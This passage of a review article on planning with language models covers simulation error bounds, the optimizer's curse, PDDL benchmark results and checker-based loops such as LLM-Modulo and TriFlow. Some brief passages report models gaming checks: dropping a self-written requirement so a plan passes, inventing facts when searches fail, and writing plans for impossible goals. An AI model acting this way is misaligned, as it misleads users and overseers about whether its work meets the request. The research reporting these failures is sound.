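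A planning checker that wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans might make these errors evenly across tasks. Or it might accept every bad plan on one task in twenty, because it lacks a rule that matters there, and reject every bad plan on the others. On the task with the missing rule, the agent will submit its first plan, right or wrong, however many attempts it has left. An average error rate does not distinguish these cases, so a checker's developers should report its errors by type of task.

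### Planning inside an inaccurate simulator

A plan that does well in a simulator may do badly in the world. The standard result on this problem is the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They describe a world as a set of N states, each with a reward, in which each action leads to other states with certain probabilities. A simulator is an α-approximation if every probability and every average reward in it is within α of the true one.

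The lemma guarantees that the simulator predicts the total or average reward over T steps to within ε, however actions are chosen, if α is no larger than roughly (ε / (N T G))², where G is the largest possible return over those steps. To keep the same guarantee over ten times as many steps, α has to be at least a hundred times smaller.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version that is easier to use. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states at any step. If it has the rewards right, and each is between 0 and 1, then over H steps its prediction of the total can be wrong by at most

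H − (1 − (1 − δ)^H) / δ.

For δ = 1%, this is about 4 out of a possible 30 points over 30 steps, and 205 out of 300 over 300 steps. A simulator that is 99% right at each step may therefore be good enough for a short plan but close to useless for a long one.

That is the worst case, which arises when the simulator wrongly predicts, at every step, a 1% chance of a fault that ends all further rewards. Most errors do less damage. For example, if a simulator gets a satellite's turning time slightly wrong before one photograph, and there is slack before the next, the rest of the schedule is unaffected.

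If a simulator predicts every plan's score to within ε, an agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted score can lose up to 2ε, because that plan may be ε worse than predicted and the best plan ε better. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that simulate several candidates and then choose. If the best candidate is ahead of the others by more than 2ε, the agent will choose it despite the errors. An error that affects all plans equally, such as taking five points off every schedule, does not change their order, but it will mislead an operator who needs to know the actual score.

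A world model learned from past plans will usually be most accurate about similar plans. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second simulation lemma, in which the possible error also grows with the difference between the behaviour being tested and the behaviour that produced the data. An agent searching for better plans than past ones is likely to move away from the data, which increases the possible error.

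*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example in which a predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on data from randomised treatments, as a separate sample confirms. But the treatment the model ranks highest lies where there is little data. Its predicted benefit is at least half of the largest possible outcome, and its real benefit is zero. The example is artificial, but it shows that a model that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner that searches for the highest prediction.

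### The optimizer's curse

Even a simulator that is right on average tends to overrate the plan an agent chooses with it, because the plan with the highest score has probably benefited from a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If ten equally good plans get scores with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring one is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. This figure grows slowly with the number of plans, from 0.85 for three to about 2 for 30. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln K) standard deviations for K candidates, which is 3.7 for a thousand.

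The optimizer's curse is weaker when plans truly differ in value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the option that looks best is overrated by 0.54 and is actually the best 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is overrated by 0.07 and is the best 98% of the time. The original paper gave the first overestimate as 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.

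When the simulator is equally accurate about all plans, the curse distorts the estimated value of the chosen plan more than the choice itself. If ten plans are equally good, the one with the highest score will be worth less than its score, but no less than the other nine. The choice gets worse when the simulator is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose an ordinary plan is worth 5 and the simulator scores it exactly, while unusual plans are worth 4 and their scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2. A single unusual plan will outscore the ordinary one 31% of the time. If the agent proposes ten unusual plans, at least one will outscore it 97.5% of the time, so searching more raises the winning score but makes the agent more likely to choose a worse plan. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes a similar point about options with different biases. It also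 cites an experiment that used an imperfect score to choose the best of a growing number of answers. As the number grew, the chosen answer's score kept rising, but its true quality rose and then fell.

One remedy is to pull noisy scores towards the average before comparing them. According to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), only half of the winner's lead over the average is real if true differences account for half the variance in the scores. Noisier scores should be pulled further, which would remove much of the unfair advantage of the unusual plans above. Another remedy is to average several runs. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation of random errors, but it does not reduce errors that every run shares, such as those caused by a wrong battery model in the simulator.

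### Why a valid plan can fail

Even a checker with no bugs can only test a plan against the written rules. Under the standard definitions in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if the goal also holds at the end. The preconditions, effects, starting state and goal all come from a model that somebody wrote, and any of them can be wrong. A satellite schedule can be valid even if the model overstates the capacity of an aged battery or the customer asked for the wrong week.

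Writing the rules more carefully helps only up to a point, because nobody can list everything that might stop an action from working. AI researchers have long known this as the qualification problem. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012) suggests treating such rules as true with a probability slightly below one. If the written rules hold for each action 99% of the time, independently, a valid 30-step plan works about 74% of the time. An agent that finds a valid plan in 97% of runs would then succeed in about 72% of runs. Further attempts at finding a valid plan could raise the 97% but not the 74%.

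Experts sometimes suspect a rule without being sure of it. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) lets them mark uncertain preconditions and effects as possible. Each combination gives a different complete model, so ten uncertain items give 1,024 models, and a plan may be valid in only some of them. An agent could prefer plans that are valid in most of the models, even if they score a little lower in the most likely one.

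That does not help with rules that nobody has thought of. An agent can discover those only by carrying out part of a plan in the world or by studying records of how earlier plans went. This is the strongest theoretical reason to let planning agents run experiments as well as use checkers and simulators. But a trial can use up fuel, samples or time that the plan needed, as Costello used up the match, and then Good's guarantee no longer applies.

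## How well language models plan without tools

Tools can only add to what a model already does alone, and language models have become much better at planning without them. In 2022, the best language models failed most planning puzzles with five blocks or fewer. Since then, a model without tools has solved more tasks than the winners of an international planning competition.

### A delivery problem in PDDL

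Most of the evidence comes from problems written in PDDL, because a program can check the answers. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the facts that can be true and the actions that can change them. The task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Suppose a truck and a parcel are both in Paris, a road connects Paris to Lyon, and the goal is for the parcel to be in Lyon. The domain file might define driving like this:

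```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The preconditions are that the truck is in the first city and that a road connects it to the second. The effects are that the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city, and unloading leaves the parcel wherever the truck is.

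A valid plan is to load the parcel, drive to Lyon and unload it. If the truck leaves first, the parcel stays in Paris and the loading step fails. If the plan leaves out the unloading, every step works but the parcel is still in the truck at the end, so the goal isn't met. A plan in which the truck drives to Lyon and back before loading anything is wasteful but still valid. Finding any valid plan is called satisficing planning, and finding a shortest one is called optimal planning.

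### When models could not plan

Researchers at Arizona State University began testing language models on planning problems in 2022. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The problems were easy, with at most five blocks. The best of the early models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) still did poorly, and its accuracy dropped sharply when its prompt contained a different worked example. People solved 78% of the problems in a preliminary trial.

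Subbarao Kambhampati, who led the group, attributed these results to "approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He argued that models piece together a likely answer from similar text in their training data. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocksworld problems. To test whether it was planning or retrieving, the group replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, even though renaming doesn't change the problem and conventional planners, which don't use the meanings of names, solve it just as easily.

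Other models had the same weakness. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten of them on 600 problems. The best model solved 62.6% with the ordinary names, but none reached 5% with the names replaced. Telling GPT-4 what each new name stood for raised its score to only 10%, although language models are usually good at translation.

OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. But it solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers gave it problems with impossible goals, it labeled them impossible 27% of the time and wrote a full plan 54% of the time. It cost $42 per 100 problems, while the conventional planner Fast Downward solved every problem on a personal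 computer, taking about a quarter of a second each.

The renaming test is good evidence that models rely on familiar words, but not that they rely on them alone. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. These figures are rough because there were only 40 problems, but matching familiar words cannot explain how the model solved 40% of them with every name replaced.

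### Frontier models against competition winners

The strongest evidence that models can now plan comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. The tasks were far harder than PlanBench's. Some had hundreds of blocks, and some solutions took more than a thousand steps.

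Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted as a success.

Three conventional planners ran on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in this field, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Scorpion Maidu solved the most of the three, 234 of 360 tasks, and LAMA solved 204. Among the language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none.

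| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: explore a planet with several vehicles | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
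| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner, because it had only one attempt per task and chance could easily shift the totals. For example, the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with the ordinary names and 39 with random ones, although random names can hardly have helped. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. The safer conclusion is that the best models now roughly match the best planners on such tasks.

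The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, but the planners were well ahead in Miconic, Sokoban and especially Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 tasks to Gemini's 16. Rovers is the domain most like satellite scheduling, since several vehicles have to take pictures, collect samples and send back data. An earlier comparison, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), also found that models struggled when a task demanded a lot of resource coordination. The average may therefore overstate how well the models do the kind of planning that specialists do.

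Some of the models' plans were long, including a valid 1,729-step elevator plan from GPT-5. If mistakes were independent, a model would need to get each step right about 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of completing a plan that long without a mistake.

Random names lowered the strongest model's score least. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 6%, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, fell from 157 to 93. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified the puzzle from its structure alone. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. If its score came mainly from remembering familiar puzzles, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise, but it lost seven in each group. This result does not fit Kambhampati's explanation, although that explanation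 fitted the models of 2023 well.

The planners still need far fewer computing resources. They run on a single processor core and typically take seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. The planners also fail more safely, because they return no plan when they run out of time, while a model may return one that does not work.

### Shorter plans, smaller models and newer models

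Corrêa and colleagues did not require short plans, and Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and building the stacks from scratch. Unnecessary steps matter more when each step uses fuel or time.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans with the shortest possible ones. The model had to collect blocks from many towers, one from each in the main version, and stack them in a given order. It found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to collect, while the classical planner LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems.

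The planners had only 60 seconds per problem, so the model's win is less decisive than it sounds. The puzzle can also be solved simply by clearing the blocks above each target and then stacking the targets in order. The researchers could calculate the shortest plan length with a one-line formula, so a short program written for this puzzle would presumably solve every problem. Even so, the model found a valid plan only about 58% of the time and a shortest plan 21% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "near-perfect precision". When each tower held two target blocks, the model succeeded about as often, but it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long.

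As the problems grew, the model began to fail occasionally, though it still solved some very large ones. An operator who sees it solve a hard problem therefore cannot assume that it will solve an easier one next.

Smaller and cheaper models are still much weaker on large problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved at most 20% of Blocksworld problems with 30 blocks. These problems were written in ordinary English rather than PDDL, which may have made them harder.

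Most planning tests of the newest models have let them use tools. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) had them write programs that choose both a robot's actions and its movements. GPT-6 Astra beat the planning baseline in 15 of the 16 environments that had one, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12. These agents could run and revise their programs, so the results do not show how well the models plan alone. When Opus 5 had only one attempt, it usually scored zero in one group of environments and never scored more than 26% there.

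### Two planning abilities

An overall success rate may also combine abilities that improve at different speeds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using 1,040 questions of eight types, each about one part of planning. They had open models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters, answer directly, reason first, or keep notes in files while searching.

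The researchers then fitted statistical models of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. The one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns a difference into a probability. The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other has a 9% chance overall.

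Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers questions such as whether the truck can load the parcel now and what would be true afterwards. They call the second structural enumeration. It covers what some sequence of actions could make true, such as the parcel being in Rome, and what must happen in every valid plan, such as the parcel being in the truck at some point.

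Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. When models had to produce their own answer about which actions could ever become possible, their average accuracy was 2.9%. They did far better when they only had to judge a suggested answer.

Another experiment gave Qwen3.5-27B help with questions about which facts could ever become true. It answered 57% correctly without help and 70% with a complete, correct list of the reachable states. It did worse with a partial list than with no list. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program. Whenever the program listed the states correctly, the final answer was right. A conventional program could supply what these models lack, but only if someone describes the problem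 to it correctly.

The division into two abilities is plausible but not firmly established. The two-ability model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, only slightly more than the 84.7% a single-ability model predicted. The study also left out the largest commercial models, which may not have this weakness.

A weakness in structural enumeration would help explain why models so rarely recognise impossible tasks. To know that no plan exists, a model has to rule out every route to the goal rather than find just one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that models recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of runs, even though the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it planned in advance and 40% when it acted step by step.

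### What is left for tools to do

A strong model may gain nothing from a planner when the rules are fully stated. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on four sets of PlanBench problems, first alone and then in a system that translates the problem into PDDL and passes it to a conventional planner. GPT-5.4 averaged 28% alone and 97.5% with the system, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 98% both ways.

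GPT-5.4's low score without tools is surprising, given how well the older GPT-5 did on harder tasks. A language model helped with the grading, so the scores are less certain than a plan checker's would be. But the contrast shows how much a tool's measured benefit depends on the model. An improvement measured with GPT-4 in 2023 is weak evidence that the same tool would help a model today.

In all these tests, the model received every fact it needed. Better reasoning cannot supply missing facts, such as a battery's current charge, and a model that knows the rules may still miscalculate their consequences. Corrêa and colleagues did not test planning with time and changing quantities, which they call an open challenge. Missing facts, possible miscalculations and this untested kind of planning are the best reasons to give a strong model datasets and simulators.

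Solvers and plan checkers are still useful for guarantees and cost. A correct solver never returns a plan that breaks the stated rules, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. Jendrik Seipp, one of the researchers behind that result, said at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". Seipp would rather have the model build a planner, and Katz, Kokel and colleagues make a similar case in *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026), citing reliability and efficiency. An operator who needs a new schedule every day could then test the planner thoroughly once and run it cheaply each day, instead of relying on the model to plan correctly every time.

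## Tests with solvers and plan checkers

A language model can work with planning software in two main ways. It can propose a plan for a checker to test, or it can describe the problem formally and leave the planning to a solver. Both designs can guarantee that a plan is valid, but only under the rules and facts that someone has written down.

### Proposing plans to a checker

The best-known design built around a checker is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. It works as a loop:

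1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. The system converts the plan into the format that each checker needs, often with the model's help.
3. The checkers test the plan. Some enforce hard rules, such as preconditions, deadlines and resource limits. Others, which may themselves be language models, judge style and preferences.
4. If the plan breaks a hard rule, a controller gathers the checkers' messages into a new prompt and the model tries again.
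5. The loop ends when every hard checker accepts the plan or the budget of attempts runs out.

The checker's message to the model can be a bare "try again", a single error or a full list of errors. People help write the rules once for each field and clarify the request once for each problem. They take no part in the exchange between the model and the checker, because a person who keeps giving hints may end up doing the planning.

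Any plan the loop outputs obeys every hard rule in the checkers. A bad plan can still pass if a rule is missing, and the loop may never output a plan, because the model has to propose a good one first.

In early tests, the plan checker VAL gave models error messages so they could correct their plans. Success on Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds of feedback, compared with about 34% for GPT-4 alone, and success on a logistics puzzle reached 70%. Success reached only about 10% on Blocksworld with the names replaced, because the models rarely proposed a plan close enough to a valid one to correct.

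Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner would have solved these puzzles with far less computation. They argue that the loop is useful for problems that don't fit into one formal notation, such as NASA mission planning, where different people and programs each approve a plan by their own criteria. Adding a checker to such a process is easier than rewriting a solver to handle a new kind of rule.

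### Models that check their own plans

Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that a language model could check its own plans, although this would be much simpler than using a separate checker. Checking is usually easier than planning, but they argued that a model that retrieves likely-looking text does not benefit when a task is easier in principle.

One research group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points in a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 solved few of the problems and was no better at judging whether a colouring was correct. It did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when it submitted its first one. Sometimes it found a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and replaced it with a wrong one. The group found similar results for planning problems.

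That result may not apply to newer models. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a prompt that tells the model to reason through the plan and then choose one of three fixed verdicts. Models that reason at length can also find mistakes before they answer. But even if self-checking now improves average performance, it doesn't guarantee that a particular plan is correct.

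### o1 with a checker

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested the loop with o1-preview. The table's last column gives the success rate that the same number of independent attempts would reach if all tasks were equally hard.

| Tasks | One attempt | With a checker | Rounds | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.7% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% |
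| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% |
| TravelPlanner trips | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

The study compared one attempt with up to ten but never had the model retry without error messages, so much of the gain could come from the extra attempts. On Blocksworld, however, o1-preview beat even the optimistic figure in the last column, so the error messages probably helped there. They probably also helped the smaller o1-mini with travel, where it went from 1.7% to 41%, while ten independent attempts would have reached about 15%.

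The source of the gain may not matter much to someone who needs a plan. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the ten attempts to keep.

The loop also made a cheap model competitive with a costlier one. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini alone got 94% right for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length, got 97% for $2.48 with a checker and up to 50 rounds. Those prices and models are out of date, but many attempts by a cheap model can still replace one by an expensive model if there is a good checker.

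This works only if the cheap model is sometimes right. Even with a checker, o1-mini solved only 10% of the long Blocksworld problems and 12.7% of the Sokoban ones. More rounds can also get expensive for a strong model. The cost of running o1-preview on 180 TravelPlanner trips rose from $68 to $432.

### Translating the problem for a solver

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a conventional planner for all the planning. An expert first writes the PDDL domain file. For each new problem, the model receives a description in English and one worked example, and writes the task file. The planner then finds a plan, which the model translates back into English.

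Without a worked example, GPT-4 wrote a task file for a five-block problem that looked correct but included an invented fact called "empty" and left out that one of the blocks was on the table. With an example, it wrote a file that the planner could solve.

The experiment had 20 problems in each of seven domains. When any valid plan counted as a solution, GPT-4 alone solved 17% of the 140 problems and the combined system solved 69%. The combined system solved every bartending problem, while GPT-4 alone solved none of them, but it failed on every Floortile problem. Without the worked example, the combined system solved no problems.

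Many planners, given enough time, will find a plan if one exists. But a planner's guarantees hold only for the problem as written, and a mistake in translating the request into that problem can go unnoticed. If a customer wants two parcels delivered to Lyon and the model leaves one out of the goal, the planner will return a valid plan for delivering the other, with no error message. An invented fact is less dangerous, because it will often make the planner fail visibly.

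### Letting the model write the rules

LLM+P still needs an expert to write the domain file. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) describes a later system in which the model drafts the rules, then validation tools and human experts correct them. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to do this without human experts.

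Their system starts with each action's name, its parameters and a short description of what it changes. The model writes the preconditions and effects of one action at a time, while a syntax checker and a second language-model prompt check for errors. Conventional planners then try to solve one sample problem with the resulting rules. If none finds a plan, several language-model agents analyze the planners' output, debate what went wrong and revise the rules.

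The researchers tested the resulting rules on ten new problems in each of ten domains and averaged the results of three runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the planners solved 95% of the problems, compared with 53% when the model wrote the rules in a single pass. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 93% and 71%.

The models achieved most of that gain without a planner, scoring 86% and 84% when simply asked to reason step by step before writing the rules. Removing the planners' feedback and the agents that discussed it lowered the full system's score to 90% for both models. The loss was largest on difficult domains, such as a bartending domain where GPT-5-mini's score fell from 33% to 7%.

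However, the score counts a problem as solved when a planner finds a plan under the generated rules, whether or not that plan would work under the true ones. Leaving out a precondition makes planning easier. If the generated rules let a truck load a parcel in a different city, a planner would easily find delivery plans, but they might all fail under the true rules. The revision process could encourage such mistakes, because it stops as soon as one planner succeeds.

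Liu, Kong and colleagues compared the generated rules with the originals and found that the generated rules contained, on average, 97–99% of the true preconditions and effects. However, a single missing precondition can ruin a plan, and the comparison did not penalise false rules the model had added. In Movie, a simple domain, the generated rules lacked 15% of the true effects, yet the planners still solved every problem. Using VAL to check the plans against the original rules would have been a better test.

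### Error messages that locate the fault

In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined translation with a feedback loop and tested how much each kind of feedback contributed. Their system plans for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robot arms.

In one example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. A robot arm then unloads them. The model writes both a task plan and a set of formal timing rules. An early check compares the plan with the rules without simulating any movement. It found that the plan had the arm start unloading while the trucks were still driving, which contradicted the rules.

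Once the plan passes this check, the model fills in the details and a control program searches for movements that the machines can make. In one example, the program reported that the trucks would meet in the middle. The model then sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which was too long for a truck that travels one metre per second. After another error report, the model found two 20-metre routes that met every requirement.

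The ablation covered seven scenes with four missions each. The researchers ran every mission five times for each model and version of the system, so each figure below comes from 140 runs.

| Version | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.9% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| No early check | 73.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| Messages report only that an error occurred | 63.6% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
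| No new plan after the control program fails | 54.3% | 42.1% | 50.0% |

This supplies the comparison missing from the o1 study. Letting the model try again with a bare error message raised success by 9 to 23 points, and detailed messages added another 11 to 24. For two of the three models, the detailed feedback helped more than the extra attempts. The early check clearly helped GPT-5, but the differences of about three points for the other models could easily be chance.

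Because the researchers repeated each mission, their results also give some indication of reliability. GPT-5 with the full system averaged 87.9% but succeeded in all five runs on only 18 of the 28 missions (64%). Nearly all the inconsistency was on the two harder missions in each scene.

The control program accepted 128 of GPT-5's 140 plans, and five of those did not do what the user had asked. Dai and colleagues also describe models that responded to a collision warning by sending the trucks one after the other. The new plan was safe and the control program accepted it, but the user had asked for the trucks to move in parallel. A model that writes its own formal requirements can satisfy a checker by dropping one of them. A person or a separate program still has to compare the final plan with the original request.

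### TravelPlanner from 2024 to 2026

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark of 1,225 trip requests, shows how much these methods can raise a score. For each request, an agent has to produce an itinerary of three to seven days. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) counts 13 rules, including eight common-sense ones, such as not repeating restaurants, and five on limits such as the budget or room type. A plan passes only if it follows every rule that applies.

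An agent based on GPT-4-Turbo originally passed 0.6% of the time when it had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself. GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4% of the time when the prompt contained all the information. *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) reached 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o, another model from 2024.

TriFlow plans trips in three stages. It first turns the request into structured requirements and retrieves only the flights, hotels and other records that fit them. It then fixes the order of the cities and fills in transport, rooms, meals and activities. It checks each choice as it goes, and later choices are not allowed to break a rule that earlier ones satisfied. Finally, it looks for remaining problems and makes up to eight rounds of small changes, such as swapping an expensive hotel for a cheaper one.

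The newer model probably explains little of the improvement. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) report pass rates of 10–25% for GPT-4o baselines without their additions. TriFlow was also not the first system to score so high. FormalVerify, a 2024 system that hands the problem to formal solving tools, scored 93.3% in Chen and colleagues' comparison. TriFlow's clearer advantage was speed, at 23 seconds per trip instead of 246.

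It is harder to say how much of the gain came from tools in general rather than from building this benchmark's rules into the system. TriFlow has separate modules for time, place, budget and preferences, which handle much of what the 13 rules test. Other systems build in the rules openly. Kambhampati and colleagues turned the benchmark's constraints into checkers, which raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's pass rate about sixfold from under 1%. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) makes each constraint a condition that the system must certify before the plan can advance.

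This approach makes sense for a company that knows its own rules. But a high score then shows that the system can satisfy rules its builders knew in advance, and is little evidence of how it would handle a new one. Chen and colleagues did not remove any part of TriFlow to measure its effect, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. A better experiment would give the system a checker for some of the rules and grade its plans on all of them.

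Nimasha and colleagues came close to doing this. When their GPT-4o planner revised plans only to fit the budget, its pass rate rose from 25% to 35%. But the share of common-sense rules that its plans satisfied fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, presumably because some cheaper choices broke rules that the planner was not checking. When it revised plans against a wider set of constraints, that share rose to 91.9%, and the pass rate rose from 20% to 45%.

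In a separate ablation, removing the component that scored draft plans lowered the system's pass rate from 52% to 30%. That component used its own measures of cost, timing, distance and variety instead of copying the 13 rules, so checking seems to keep at least some of its benefit even when it doesn't match the rules exactly. The evidence is weak, though, because the unimproved baseline's pass rate varies between 10% and 25% across the paper's experiments.

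TriFlow delivered an itinerary for all 180 requests, but 16 of the itineraries broke a rule. On the hardest third of requests, one itinerary in five was wrong. A strict LLM-Modulo loop with a complete set of rules would have returned no itinerary in those cases, which is safer for a traveller about to pay for the trip.

### When the facts or needs are not stated

TravelPlanner gives agents facts in tidy databases, but *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) made them search for facts in 8,210 saved web documents, some of them outdated or contradictory. Many requests identified a destination only by a cropped photograph. The researchers checked each detail of the plan, such as a flight number or departure time, against a hidden table of correct facts.

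Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model on complex requests, getting 68.6% of details right with 37 tool calls per request. GPT-4o got 51.4% right with 11 calls. More searching alone did not ensure accuracy, since Qwen3-VL-235B made 29 calls and got only 45.6% right. When a search failed, agents often filled the gap from memory instead of trying again.

Few plans met every hard constraint, even though plans could exceed the stated budget by up to 50%. GPT-4o produced such a plan for 5.6% of requests when it had to identify the place in a photograph with an image-search tool, and for 13.2% when the request named the place.

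A plan checker would not have solved the main problem, because it needs its own reliable source of facts. It can add up the prices in an itinerary, but if the agent invented a cheap flight, the total will be wrong and the plan may still pass.

In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to clean data but added needs that the traveller doesn't state. A request might mention small children or a disability, and the agent has to choose places with suitable facilities. TREK has 533 solvable requests and 267 impossible ones. The researchers supplied a plan that gets full marks for every solvable request, so a low score on these cannot be due to an impossible task.

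The best of 15 agents, based on GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, compared with 6.6% for the median agent. GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs in only 46.3% of the requests that had any, but passed each of the other tests at least 86.7% of the time. Some of the failures on unstated needs may be differences of opinion, because the benchmark uses a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller and a sensible person might choose others. GPT-5.6 did far better at recognising impossible requests, refusing 97% of them for the right reason.

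These scores can't be compared directly with TriFlow's 91.1% because the models and tasks differ, and the agents in VeriTrip and TREK had search tools but no checker that returned errors in a draft plan. Such a checker would probably help with budgets and opening hours. It could help with unstated needs only after someone had identified those needs and written them as rules.

Giving agents an exact tool did not ensure correct plans. TREK gave every agent a free travel-time calculator that used the same formula as the grader. The best agent still allowed too little travel time on 13% of the relevant requests, and the worst on 94%.

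## Comparisons with and without datasets and specialist software

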